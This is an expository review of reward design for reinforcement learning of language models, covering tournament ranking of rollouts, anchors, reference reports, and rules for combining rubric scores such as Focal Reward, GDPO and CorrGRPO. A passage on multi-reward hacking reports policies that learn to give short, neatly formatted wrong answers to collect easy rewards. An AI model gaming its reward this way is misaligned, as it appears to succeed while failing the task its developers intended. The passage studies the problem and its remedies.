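In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed formats from sports tournaments, which also have to rank many competitors without playing every match. They trained a policy with 8 billion parameters to plan trips using map and ticket searches, and they ranked each group of eight rollouts in one of five ways. Each comparison took two judge calls, one for each order of the two rollouts. The last column gives the trained policy's win rate, in percent, against plans written by strong commercial models. The win rate before reinforcement learning was 16.4%.

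| Format | How it works | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single anchor | Every rollout meets one that the policy wrote without random sampling | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | In each of three rounds, rollouts with equal records meet | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | Random draw; a rollout leaves after two defeats | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | Comparisons with the anchor set the draw; a rollout leaves after one defeat | 14 | 32.5 |
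| Round robin | Every rollout meets every other | 28 | 32.9 |

Without seeding, an unlucky draw can eliminate a good rollout early. In a random single-elimination draw of eight, the two best rollouts are in the same half three times out of seven, so the second best can't reach the final. The seeded format first compares every rollout with the anchor, which takes seven comparisons and gives a rough order. It then pairs the top seed with the bottom seed, and so on, so that strong rollouts meet late. Rollouts that lose in the same round are ranked by their average scores up to that point.

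Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded elimination estimates advantages almost as accurately as the round robin with half the compute. Their table supports this only indirectly, because it shows the trained policies' win rates, not how often each format ranked the rollouts in the same order as the round robin. The test also used only 250 queries, so each win rate has a sampling error of roughly three points. The 0.4-point gap between the top two formats therefore means little, and even the 4.7-point gap between seeded elimination and the single anchor is uncertain.

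Group size had a clearer effect. With seeded elimination, the win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. A seeded tournament of 16 takes 30 comparisons, only two more than a round robin of eight. A developer who can run a limited number of comparisons would probably do better to add rollouts than to make more comparisons between the same ones, provided there is enough compute to generate them.

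All five formats convert the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best rollout to 0 for the worst, and then calculate advantages as GRPO does. Because the rewards in a group are never all identical, every group contributes to training. In a group of eight, the best rollout always gets an advantage of +1.53 and the second-best gets +1.09, no matter how much they differ in quality.

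GRPO with pointwise scores reached only 16.4%, no better than before training. Much of the gap between pointwise scoring and tournaments may come from the judges' inputs, because the pointwise judge received only the final answers, while the pairwise judge also received the reasoning and the searches.

### Fixed anchors from an earlier policy

Wang and colleagues also tested fixed references. Before training, a frozen reference policy writes several answers, called *anchors*, to each prompt. During training, the judge compares each new rollout with every anchor, but never with other rollouts. The rollout's reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors it beats.

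Comparing each of m rollouts with each of n anchors takes m × n comparisons. A round robin takes m(m − 1)/2, so anchors save calls only if n is less than (m − 1)/2, which for eight rollouts means three anchors or fewer. The main experiments used eight anchors for eight rollouts, which takes 64 comparisons, more than twice the 28 in a round robin. Yet the reported training time was shorter with anchors, at 10.6 hours compared with 13.2 for the round robin, which is hard to explain unless the timed runs used fewer anchors.

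The main argument for fixed anchors is about stability. Suppose the anchors came from the current policy. As the policy improved, so would they, and a story that used to beat six of eight anchors might beat only four without having become any worse. Wang and colleagues express this by splitting the gradient of the expected reward J into two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r\big]$$

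Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and π_θ(o | x) is the probability that the policy writes answer o to prompt x. The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second arises because changing the policy also changes the anchors and therefore the reward r. If the anchors are fixed, the second term is zero and the reward function stays the same as the policy changes.

The argument is correct but may matter less than it seems. A policy's win rate against itself is always one half, so when the references are drawn from the policy, the two terms of the gradient cancel and no update could raise the expected reward. But training algorithms treat the references as fixed during each update and use only the first term. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so if better references lower every rollout's reward equally, the advantages stay the same.

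Fixed anchors have the opposite weakness. Once every rollout beats all eight anchors, every reward is 0.8 and the policy stops learning. Jia and colleagues considered using the best answer from an earlier group as the reference, but rejected the idea because they found that the answer soon became too weak to be a useful comparison as the policy improved.

Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with anchors drawn from itself, so their stability argument remains theoretical. The closest test is their round robin, whose references also come from the current policy. Without repeated votes, the fixed anchors did better than the round robin in 16 of 20 comparisons. On AlpacaEval2, a set of everyday requests, the policy trained with fixed anchors and the larger judge won 39.4% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers, against 38.7% for the round robin. But the fixed anchors had more than twice as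 many comparisons per group, which could explain differences of this size.

Round robin and anchors both beat a common design that uses fewer judge calls and rewards each rollout with the judge's probability of preferring it to a single reference. The single-reference design reached 35.8% with the larger judge. With the smaller judge, it reached only 32.8% even when given as many judge calls as the other two, compared with 36.4% for round robin and 35.8% for anchors. Adding anchors generally helped, but the benefit levelled off, and 256 anchors sometimes did slightly worse than fewer, perhaps because many were nearly the same.

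### A prepared reference report

Some developers use a reference answer instead of a rollout. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained agents that search the web and write long reports. For each open-ended task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a reference report. The judge gives the policy's report and the reference report separate scores from 0 to 10 on every criterion, and a program combines each set into a weighted total J between 0 and 1. The final score is

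$$\text{Score} = \frac{J(\text{candidate})}{J(\text{candidate}) + J(\text{reference})}$$

A score above 0.5 means the candidate beat the reference. If the candidate totals 0.72 and the reference 0.80, the score is 0.47. The program then converts scores into five reward levels. Scores of 0.5 or more earn the full reward of 1, scores below 0.425 earn 0, and scores in between earn 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A candidate therefore earns nothing until its total reaches about 74% of the reference's, and nothing extra for exceeding the reference. A policy that regularly equals the reference would no longer get a useful training signal, as with anchors it had outgrown.

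Xie and colleagues chose this design after two others failed. They first scored each report alone, marking every criterion as unmet, partly met or met. About half of the reports scored close to 1, so good and bad reports got similar scores. They then recorded only whether each report won, tied or lost against a stronger model's report. Their policy was still weaker than that model, so it lost nearly every time and the scores fell towards zero. Graded scores solved the second problem, because a report that loses narrowly scores higher than one that loses badly.

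It is less clear how the reference solved the first problem. In the paper's main description, the judge reads both reports together, which supposedly allows finer distinctions, but in an appendix the two are scored separately. If the scoring is separate, the reference can't affect the candidate's scores. Dividing by a total that includes the reference's score also can't reorder the rollouts for a given prompt or break ties between them. The reference would then only make scores comparable across tasks, and the improvement within a group would have to come from the finer scale, which replaced three grades with a range from 0 to 10. If the judge reads the reports together, the comparison may make it score less generously.

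Xie and colleagues also checked whether the rankings depend on the judge. For 45 tasks, they ranked the same three reports once with the original judge (a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters) and once with GPT-OSS-20B. They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. The average was 0.674. The judges ordered 113 of 135 pairs the same way. They agreed completely on 28 tasks, disagreed about one pair on 12 and about two pairs on 5. They disagreed mostly about reports with similar scores. Rollouts from one policy are often similar, so agreement during training could be lower.

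### Why a middling reference works best

A reference that beats every rollout, or loses to every rollout, can't show which of two rollouts is better. The random draw, the outgrown anchors and the unbeatable report all have this problem. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, for benchmarks that rank models by comparing each with a single anchor model.

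One study used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor for the rest, on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It compared each resulting ranking with one based on all 231 pairs of models, and repeated the process with five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength, whose ranking put 5 pairs in the wrong order (Kendall's τ = 0.957). The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with 21 pairs in the wrong order (τ = 0.818). Very weak models also made poor anchors.

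The same pattern appeared when Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the rankings with human votes. Replacing the worst anchor with the best raised Kendall's τ by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Replacing the worst judge with the best raised it by 0.18 when all pairs were used. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge, although developers usually take much more care over the judge.

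This happens because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two models both lose to the anchor on a prompt, we can't tell from that prompt which is better unless the judge also records how badly each lost. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for a pair of models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% with o3 Mini, the best choice.

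The same counting applies to a group of rollouts: if w rollouts beat the reference and l lose to it, win-or-loss verdicts separate w × l pairs. In a group of eight, the seven rollouts other than the reference form 21 pairs. If the reference ranks in the middle, it splits the seven into three and four, and the verdicts separate 12 pairs. If the reference is the best or worst rollout, they separate none, because the other seven all get the same verdict.

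The study ranked finished models by averaging over hundreds of prompts, whereas training ranks each group of rollouts on a single prompt, so applying the result to training is an extrapolation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that "middling" is relative to the models being compared, so stronger models need a stronger anchor. In training, the comparison is among the policy's own rollouts, which keep improving. That favours taking references from the current policy, or at least replacing fixed anchors occasionally, so that the standard stays stable between replacements without falling far behind the policy.

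### When judgments go in circles

All designs that skip comparisons assume that judgments are *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. LLM judges sometimes violate this by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Changing the criteria from pair to pair, as Open Rubric System does, may cause such cycles, but noise alone can also produce them under a fixed rubric.

A single reference hides the cycle. If A is the reference, C beats it and B loses to it, so C gets a higher reward than B, although B beats C directly. Drawing B or C as the reference causes the same problem, so every possible reference produces an order that contradicts a direct comparison. Fixed anchors also hide the cycle because the rollouts are never compared with each other, though using several anchors makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

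If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner of an elimination tournament depends on the draw. C wins if A meets B first, and A wins if B meets C first. A round robin works best because each rollout has one win and one loss, so all three tie and the cycle has no effect on training. Scores given to each rollout alone can't form a cycle, since they are numbers on a scale.

Wang and colleagues repair cycles in their round robin with the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair and prefers A to B by 7 to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. The order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, fewer than any other order, so the repair discards the narrow preference for C over A. In practice, they use a faster approximation that accepts the most lopsided verdicts first and skips any later verdict that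 would complete a cycle. Without the repair, scores on AlpacaEval2 fell by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one. The repair depends on repeated votes. With one vote per pair, all three verdicts in a cycle have equal support, so the repair picks an arbitrary order, whereas counting wins would leave all three tied.

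## Turning the score vector into a reward

A judge that applies a rubric returns K scores, but GRPO needs one number per rollout. The rule that turns the score vector into that number is called the *scalarizer*, and the choice of rule can determine which of two rollouts the policy learns from. In the lighthouse example, Story A lacks the requested first-person narrator but is accurate and clear, with scores of (0, 9, 9). Story B is narrated by the keeper but is weaker on the other two criteria, with scores of (10, 6, 5).

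| Rule | How it computes the reward | Story A | Story B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | Σ w_k s_k | 7.2 | 6.4 | A |
| Equal weights | Σ s_k / K | 6 | 7 | B |
| Minimum | min s_k | 0 | 5 | B |
| Veto | Σ w_k s_k if the rollout meets every hard rule, otherwise 0 | 0 | 6.4 | B |

The judge's scores are the same in every row. Only the price of a broken rule changes.

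### Fixed weights

A weighted sum assumes that the trade-off between any two qualities is constant. With weights of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), one point of accuracy is worth two points on the first-person rule, whether the story's accuracy is very poor or nearly perfect.

If accuracy and clarity keep equal weights, the stories tie when the rule's weight is about 0.26. Raising that weight from 0.25 to 0.27 changes the reward from training the policy towards the third-person story to training it away, and few developers could justify a weight that precisely.

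Choosing weights for each question separately doesn't help much. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o assign weights to the criteria of every training question, then compared these weights with equal weights on three policies. Averaged over six benchmarks, the smallest policy scored 0.2 points lower with the tailored weights, and the other two scored 0.6 and 0.9 points higher.

Sums with negative weights also depend on getting the signs right. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) adds up signed points for every criterion an answer meets, then reshapes the total into a continuous reward with partial credit. The accuracy of its 14-billion-parameter policy on heart-related HealthBench questions rose from 0.362 to 0.502, close to the 0.508 of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. But the paper's illustrative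 rubric for chest pain gives −2 points to "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions", which, read literally, would penalize the safe answer.

### The minimum and the veto

If the reward is the minimum score, a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. This requires scores to mean the same thing across criteria, so that a 5 for clarity is as bad as a 5 for accuracy. The minimum also ignores improvements that don't raise the lowest score. Story B's accuracy score could rise from 6 to 10 and its reward would still be 5. Each additional criterion also gives the judge another chance to lower a good rollout's reward by mistake.

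With a veto, a rollout that breaks a hard rule gets a reward of 0 however well it does on the other criteria, which can still be traded off against each other. This is a natural way to treat a safety condition, but it doesn't distinguish between rollouts that fail. Even the best model in Maloo's tests failed a mandatory criterion on most tasks, so a policy facing tasks like these would often produce groups in which every reward is 0. False alarms also add up across rules. If a rubric has five hard rules and the judge wrongly fails a rollout on each of them 5% of the time, independently, about 23% of flawless rollouts get a reward of 0.

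In Huang and colleagues' tests, policies trained with the veto or the minimum did worse than those trained with weighted sums, averaging 2.9 to 5.1 points below the better of the two sums. On AlpacaEval 2, the largest policy won 63.4% of comparisons before training, 57.5% after training with the veto and 61.1% after training with the minimum. But these benchmarks mostly measure general quality, and a developer might accept lower scores on them in return for fewer broken rules.

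### When criteria depend on each other

A weighted sum also assumes that a point on one criterion is worth the same regardless of the scores on the others. This fails when criteria overlap. In the bicarbonate rubric, separate items reward applying the dose formula (5 points), showing the arithmetic (3) and using the patient's weight and blood values accurately (3). A reply that does one calculation properly will probably earn all 11 points, half of the 22 available, although nobody decided that the calculation should count for that much.

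In programming, the criteria depend on each other even more strictly. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) rewards a program for valid syntax, for compiling, for running and for passing all tests, and each step requires the one before it. A program with a syntax error therefore earns none of these rewards. Rewarding the steps separately has some use, because a policy that can't yet pass the tests can still learn to write code that compiles.

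A worse problem arises when one quality is worthless without another. A short answer to a mathematics problem is better than a long one only if it is right. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove that adding the two rewards can still drive the policy towards the easier one. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a short answer earns one point, and no answer is both. A short guess always earns one point, while working the problem out succeeds 90% of the time and so averages 0.9. Training ends with the policy guessing, even if it starts out working problems out far more often than it guesses.

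The proof applies to an idealized form of GRPO that always follows the average update. It covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher combined reward for one success than for none. The proof doesn't cover the minimum, because a rollout that succeeds on only one of the two gets a combined reward of zero.

Adjusting the weights helps only partly. In the same model, solving a problem yields more reward than answering briefly if the policy's success rate times the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on brevity. On a problem that the policy solves one time in ten, correctness would need more than ten times the weight of brevity, so no single weight suits both easy and hard problems. In experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues, a lower weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

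Accuracy can collapse quickly even as the total reward rises. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09, because the policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers.

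The usual remedy is to reward the easy quality only when the important one is present. Li, Woo and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose as the main reward the one that changes the policy least, because they expect exploitable rewards to cause large changes. They then give a rollout the secondary reward only if it earns the main one. With correctness and brevity as the rewards, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained on the sum of the two rewards. Its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

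Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *GDPO*, working at Nvidia with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how many answers to AIME competition problems exceeded the limit. Giving the reward only to correct answers made the policy prioritize accuracy over length, as intended. Under GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%.

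Open-ended tasks need a judge to decide whether the condition holds. *MetaRubric* (2026) credits a criterion only if the answer covers it and supports it with evidence, and caps the reward if the answer makes unsupported claims elsewhere. The cap is a softer veto, because good scores on the listed criteria can't fully make up for those unsupported claims. For the lighthouse stories, crediting accuracy and clarity only when the story is in the first person would give the same result as the veto, and would be just as vulnerable to mistakes in judging whether the story follows that rule.

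### Focal Reward step by step

Huang and colleagues keep the weighted sum but recompute its weights for every group of rollouts. Their method, *Focal Reward*, gives more weight to criteria on which the group's better rollouts still do badly. It is named after focal loss, which focuses a classifier's training on the examples it still classifies poorly.

The method first calculates ordinary rewards from the base weights, using the win-or-loss rule for margins. With base weights of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), A beats B narrowly, so their rewards are +1 and −1. These rewards determine how much each rollout counts in the next step:

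$$r_i = \frac{\exp(R_i/T)}{\sum_{m=1}^{G}\exp(R_m/T)}$$

T controls how much more the better rollouts count than the worse ones. At the standard setting of T = 10, A counts for 0.55 and B for 0.45. In a group of eight, the best rollout can count at most about 16 times as much as the worst.

The saturation of criterion k is then a weighted average of the rollouts' scores, divided by the maximum score:

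$$P^{(k)} = \frac{1}{S_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i\,\bar{s}_i^{(k)}$$

where s̄_i^(k) is rollout i's score on the criterion, averaged over all the references the judge saw beside it. For the lighthouse stories, saturation is 0.45 for the first-person rule, 0.76 for accuracy and 0.72 for clarity.

Next, the method multiplies each base weight by the square of the remaining headroom, 1 − P:

$$\tilde{w}^{(k)} = w^{(k)}\,\big(1 - P^{(k)}\big)^{2}$$

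The full formula adds a small constant to the headroom and allows exponents other than 2. Here the products are about 0.060, 0.022 and 0.031. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives weights of about (0.53, 0.19, 0.28).

Finally, the method recalculates the margins from the same scores. A's total falls to about 4.2 and B's rises to about 7.8. B, the story that does what the user asked, now leads by 3.6. This is well above the threshold of 1, so B gets +2 and A gets −2.

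Weighting by reward matters here because A had the higher reward. If both stories had counted equally, the saturation of the first-person rule would have been 0.5 and its new weight 0.45. When the leading rollouts share a fault, counting them more lowers the saturation of the rule they break and so raises its weight. The same thing happened with the real Tong Chi Ming prompt, where the first-person rule's weight rose from 37.5% to 78.2% and a rollout that spoke as Tong Chi Ming ranked first.

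The arithmetic took 50 milliseconds per training step, compared with 14 for fixed weights, which is negligible when a step lasts several minutes. It also requires no further calls to the judge.

### How well Focal Reward works

Huang and colleagues trained three policies on general and scientific prompts and tested them on six benchmarks, covering instruction following, difficult user requests, writing, emotional intelligence, graduate-level science and medical conversations. The table gives the average scores.

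| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o's weights | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Focal Reward's improvements over the fixed rules were modest but very consistent. Its better version beat the best fixed rule by 2.2, 1.4 and 2.5 points. The paper reports a win in all 18 combinations of policy and benchmark, but that count uses the better of two versions each time. Counted separately, the versions won 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception was Arena-Hard with Qwen3-8B, where Focal Reward from equal weights scored 59.8 and both fixed sums scored slightly above 60. More than half of the largest policy's total gain came from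 Arena-Hard, where its score rose from 80.2 to 88.7. Its average gain on the other five benchmarks was 1.3 points.

The scores on individual criteria suggest that Focal Reward works as intended. Huang and colleagues classed a criterion as hard if the untrained policy averaged below 5 on it. Compared with fixed weights, Focal Reward raised the pass rate on hard criteria by 5.1 to 10.4 percentage points, for example from 39.2% to 47.4% for Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts. Pass rates on easy criteria rose or fell by less than one point. The average score over all criteria hardly changed (8.48 to 8.52 in the same case), so an overall rubric score would not have shown most of the difference.

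Two ablations on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that Focal Reward's gain over fixed equal weights comes from updating the weights as the policy changes and from giving better rollouts more influence on the saturation estimate. On the four general benchmarks, Focal Reward averaged 48.6 and fixed equal weights about 46.1. The average dropped to 46.7 when all rollouts counted equally in the saturation estimate. When the focal weights were computed once and then frozen, it was 46.0, no better than with fixed equal weights.

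Developers give up some control in return. The adjusted weights ended up very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, whether training started from equal weights or from weights chosen by GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues reasonably present this as robustness. It also means that if a developer deliberately gave clarity a low weight, the method could partly undo that decision because clarity still has room to improve.

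### What the theory proves

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical justification in two parts. For a list of weights a, they bound the chance that the margin between two rollouts points in the wrong direction. In the simplest case, the bound is

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a^{\top}\eta)^2}{2\,a^{\top}\Sigma a}\right)$$

where η measures how strongly each criterion points in the direction that would improve the policy, and Σ describes the noise in the scores. Good weights favour strong signals over noisy ones. If the noise is equal and independent across criteria, the best weights are proportional to η.

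They then assume that a criterion's useful signal is proportional to its base weight times a power of its headroom. The best weights therefore have the same form, which Focal Reward uses. Fixed weights are optimal when every criterion has the same headroom, and they do worse relative to the best weights as headroom becomes more uneven.

Most of this conclusion is already in the assumption. The proof shows that the weights are right if headroom indicates what the policy can usefully learn, but a criterion can also have headroom because it is impossible to meet, it doesn't suit the prompt, or the judge misinterprets it. If all eight rollouts score 0 on a criterion, Focal Reward raises its weight more than any other criterion's, even though it can't distinguish between the rollouts. The added weight only shrinks the margins produced by the rest of the rubric.

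Huang and colleagues also prove that a criterion's saturation can't be determined from score differences alone. Adding a constant b to every score on one criterion, within the limits of the scale, changes no margin, so the base rewards and the rollouts' shares r_i stay the same. But it changes that criterion's saturation by b/S_max. Focal Reward therefore needs the absolute scores to be meaningful.

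This can reverse a result. Suppose a stricter judge takes 4 points off every accuracy and clarity score, giving A (0, 5, 5) and B (10, 2, 1). A's base margin is still 0.8, but accuracy and clarity now look far from saturated, so the focal weights become about (0.15, 0.40, 0.45) and A wins by 4.3 to 2.7. Both judges give the same score differences between the stories, but training on the stricter judge's scores teaches the policy to ignore the user's request.

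The margin normally cancels a judge's leniency or strictness, but Focal Reward reintroduces it through the weights. Hard rules are especially affected because they score 0 or 10, while a judge may rarely rate decent text below 6. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated scores would distort the weights. They used the same judge in all their training runs, so the comparison between rules is fair, but the runs don't show how the method behaves with a stricter judge.

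### Normalizing each criterion first

All the rules so far combine the criterion scores into one reward per rollout before GRPO compares the group, which loses information. Suppose a group has two rollouts, scored on two yes-or-no criteria. If one rollout meets both criteria and the other meets neither, their totals are 2 and 0. If the better rollout meets only one, the totals are 1 and 0. GRPO divides by the group's spread, so the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, and the better rollout gets no extra credit for meeting the second criterion.

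The main proposal of Liu and colleagues, published in January 2026, is to normalize each criterion separately and add the results afterwards. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO, calculates

$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{s_i^{(k)} - \mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}, \qquad A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_i^{(k)}$$

where mean_k and std_k are the group's mean and standard deviation on criterion k. With equal weights of 1, the rollout that meets both criteria now gets +2 and the one that meets a single criterion gets +1. (Liu and colleagues print 1.41 and 0.71, because they calculate the standard deviation slightly differently.) A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of criteria.

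Liu and colleagues give a further example in which they wrongly claim that GDPO provides a training signal where GRPO provides none. Three rollouts each meet one of two criteria. The first two meet one criterion and the third meets the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO provides no signal. The GDPO advantages are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) on one criterion and the negatives of those values on the other, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO provides no signal either.

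The measured gains are mostly small. In teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out the division by the spread would also separate the two cases above, but models trained that way produced the required format 0% of the time. Training a small model with a length limit under GRPO cut its accuracy on AIME problems from 29.8% to 23.1%, while GDPO kept it at 29.4% and produced fewer overlong answers. GDPO also made conditional rewards work better. A 7-billion-parameter model that received the length reward only for correct answers reached 57.7% with GDPO and 53.3% with GRPO.

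Programs checked the answers in all of these tests. When a judge scores them instead, normalization can amplify noise. Within one group, GDPO is a weighted sum, with each weight divided by the spread of the scores on that criterion. If every rollout scores between 8.0 and 8.1 for clarity, that difference gets as much influence as a range from 2 to 9 on accuracy, even if it is only noise.

The lighthouse stories are an extreme case because there are only two rollouts. Every criterion gives +1 to the better story and −1 to the other, whatever the gap. With equal weights, A now wins because it leads on two of the three criteria, although B had the higher equal-weight sum, 7 to 6. B's 10-point lead on the first-person rule counts no more than A's 3-point lead on accuracy. Larger groups reduce this effect but don't remove it.

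In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) extend the method to graded scores. They train models to describe images, with rewards for correctness, completeness and fluency. They prove that if GRPO sums the scores before normalizing, it can't distinguish between score lists with the same total, such as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), when the competing rollouts are fixed. This is a fault only if the weights are wrong, since the right weights would make equal totals equally good. Still, they report better captions with separate normalization than with ordinary GRPO.

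*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) normalizes three dimensions that a preference model learned without a rubric. Its 8-billion-parameter policy won 56.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.9% for GRPO with a reward model that gives a single score. The paper proves that improving one dimension doesn't raise the reward if the weighted losses on the others are larger, which is true of any weighted sum. Normalization adds a limit on how much a single dimension can contribute. The AlpacaEval comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of that limit, because the reward models were also of different types and a monitor adjusted the weights during training.

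### Dividing by correlations

Hu and colleagues start from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the summed scores. The variance of a sum of scores is the sum of all their variances and covariances, so when criteria rise and fall together, the standard deviation grows and the advantages shrink. GRPO thus already corrects a little for overlap, but a criterion with a large numerical range dominates this correction. In one of their examples, the first two of three criteria are nearly duplicates, yet the third accounts for 91% of the total variance.

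CorrGRPO keeps the summed reward in the numerator and replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which don't depend on the range:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_{k} \big(s_i^{(k)} - \mathrm{mean}_k\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{l} \rho_{kl}}}$$

where ρ_kl is the correlation between criteria k and l within the group, and the scores already include any weights. All the rollouts in a group share the same denominator, so CorrGRPO can't change which rollout wins or by what proportion. A still beats B under the original weights. The method only changes how strongly each group affects the policy compared with other groups.

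CorrGRPO treats the two yes-or-no criteria in the opposite way from GDPO. When one rollout meets both criteria and the other meets neither, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, the same as when the better rollout meets only one. The criteria are perfectly correlated in the first case, and CorrGRPO counts criteria that always agree as one. This makes sense for a program that compiles and therefore runs, but less sense for a story that happens to be both accurate and funny.

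After training with CorrGRPO, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved an average of 51.5% of programming problems across four test sets, compared with 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average at the three smaller model sizes, though its lead over GRPO was as small as 0.8 points. Hu and colleagues didn't test it with a judge's rubric scores. Unlike in GRPO, the advantages it computes depend on the scale of the scores, so moving from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-10 scale would make every update ten times as strong unless the developer compensated.

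### Rewards from a table of wins

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, change both the weights and the sum, and they test the result on open-ended requests. A judge compares every pair of rollouts on every criterion, and a program records how often each rollout wins. This produces a table with one row per rollout and one column per criterion. A column gets more weight if its win rates vary widely, and less if it closely resembles other columns:

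$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{l \neq k} (1 - \rho_{kl})$$

where σ_k is the spread of column k after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. If every rollout does equally well on a criterion, the spread is zero and so is d_k. That avoids the problem Focal Reward has with criteria that nobody meets.

For the lighthouse stories, A wins on accuracy and clarity, and B wins on the first-person rule. Accuracy and clarity rank the stories identically, so they share their influence. The table gives them weights of 0.25 each and gives the first-person rule 0.5. A further formula blends these with the base weights, giving about 0.32 each for accuracy and clarity and 0.36 for the first-person rule.

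The method then constructs an imaginary best rollout from the group's highest value in each column and an imaginary worst one from the lowest. A rollout's reward is its distance from the worst divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and the best. A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45. A still wins because the table records only which rollout won on each criterion, not by how much, and so omits the 10-point gap.

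A distance-based reward treats uneven rollouts differently from a weighted average. Take two equally weighted criteria with values from 0 to 1. Rollouts at (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0.5) have the same average, but the distance-based reward is 0.75 for the balanced one and 0.69 for the uneven one. Among weak rollouts, the uneven one scores higher, with 0.31 for (0.5, 0) and 0.25 for (0.25, 0.25). The rule rewards balance only in rollouts that are already fairly good. In one group that Shen, Liu and colleagues describe, a weighted average put one rollout ahead of another by 0.67 to 0.62, and the distance-based reward reversed the order.

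Qwen3-8B averaged 63.0 on four open-ended benchmarks when trained with MatrixReward. With the same win rates and combined weights but ordinary averaging, it reached 59.8. With only the base weights, it reached 60.2. Using separate scores for each rollout instead of comparisons gave 57.9, so the pairwise judging contributed more than either change to the formula. The same model judged both the training and the benchmarks, which may have raised the scores of all versions, but probably most for those whose policies best fit that judge's preferences.

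Filling the table takes 112 judge calls for eight rollouts and four criteria. Judging all criteria in one call per pair reduced this to 28 calls and lowered the average by only 0.8 points.

These tests also included GDPO and several rules that adapt the weights during training, and most of them did poorly. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, GDPO averaged 55.6, compared with 54.8 for ordinary GRPO with one overall score. With Qwen2.5-7B, the two tied at 38.3. The adaptive method from Yuan and colleagues, which raises the weights of criteria that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving, scored 52.2 with Qwen3-8B, below GRPO. Yet in their own mathematics tests, it had raised average accuracy from 37.5% with fixed weights to 60.7%. Part of the difference may be that the criteria in those tests (accuracy, format and length) are easy to tell apart, while criteria for an open-ended answer often overlap.

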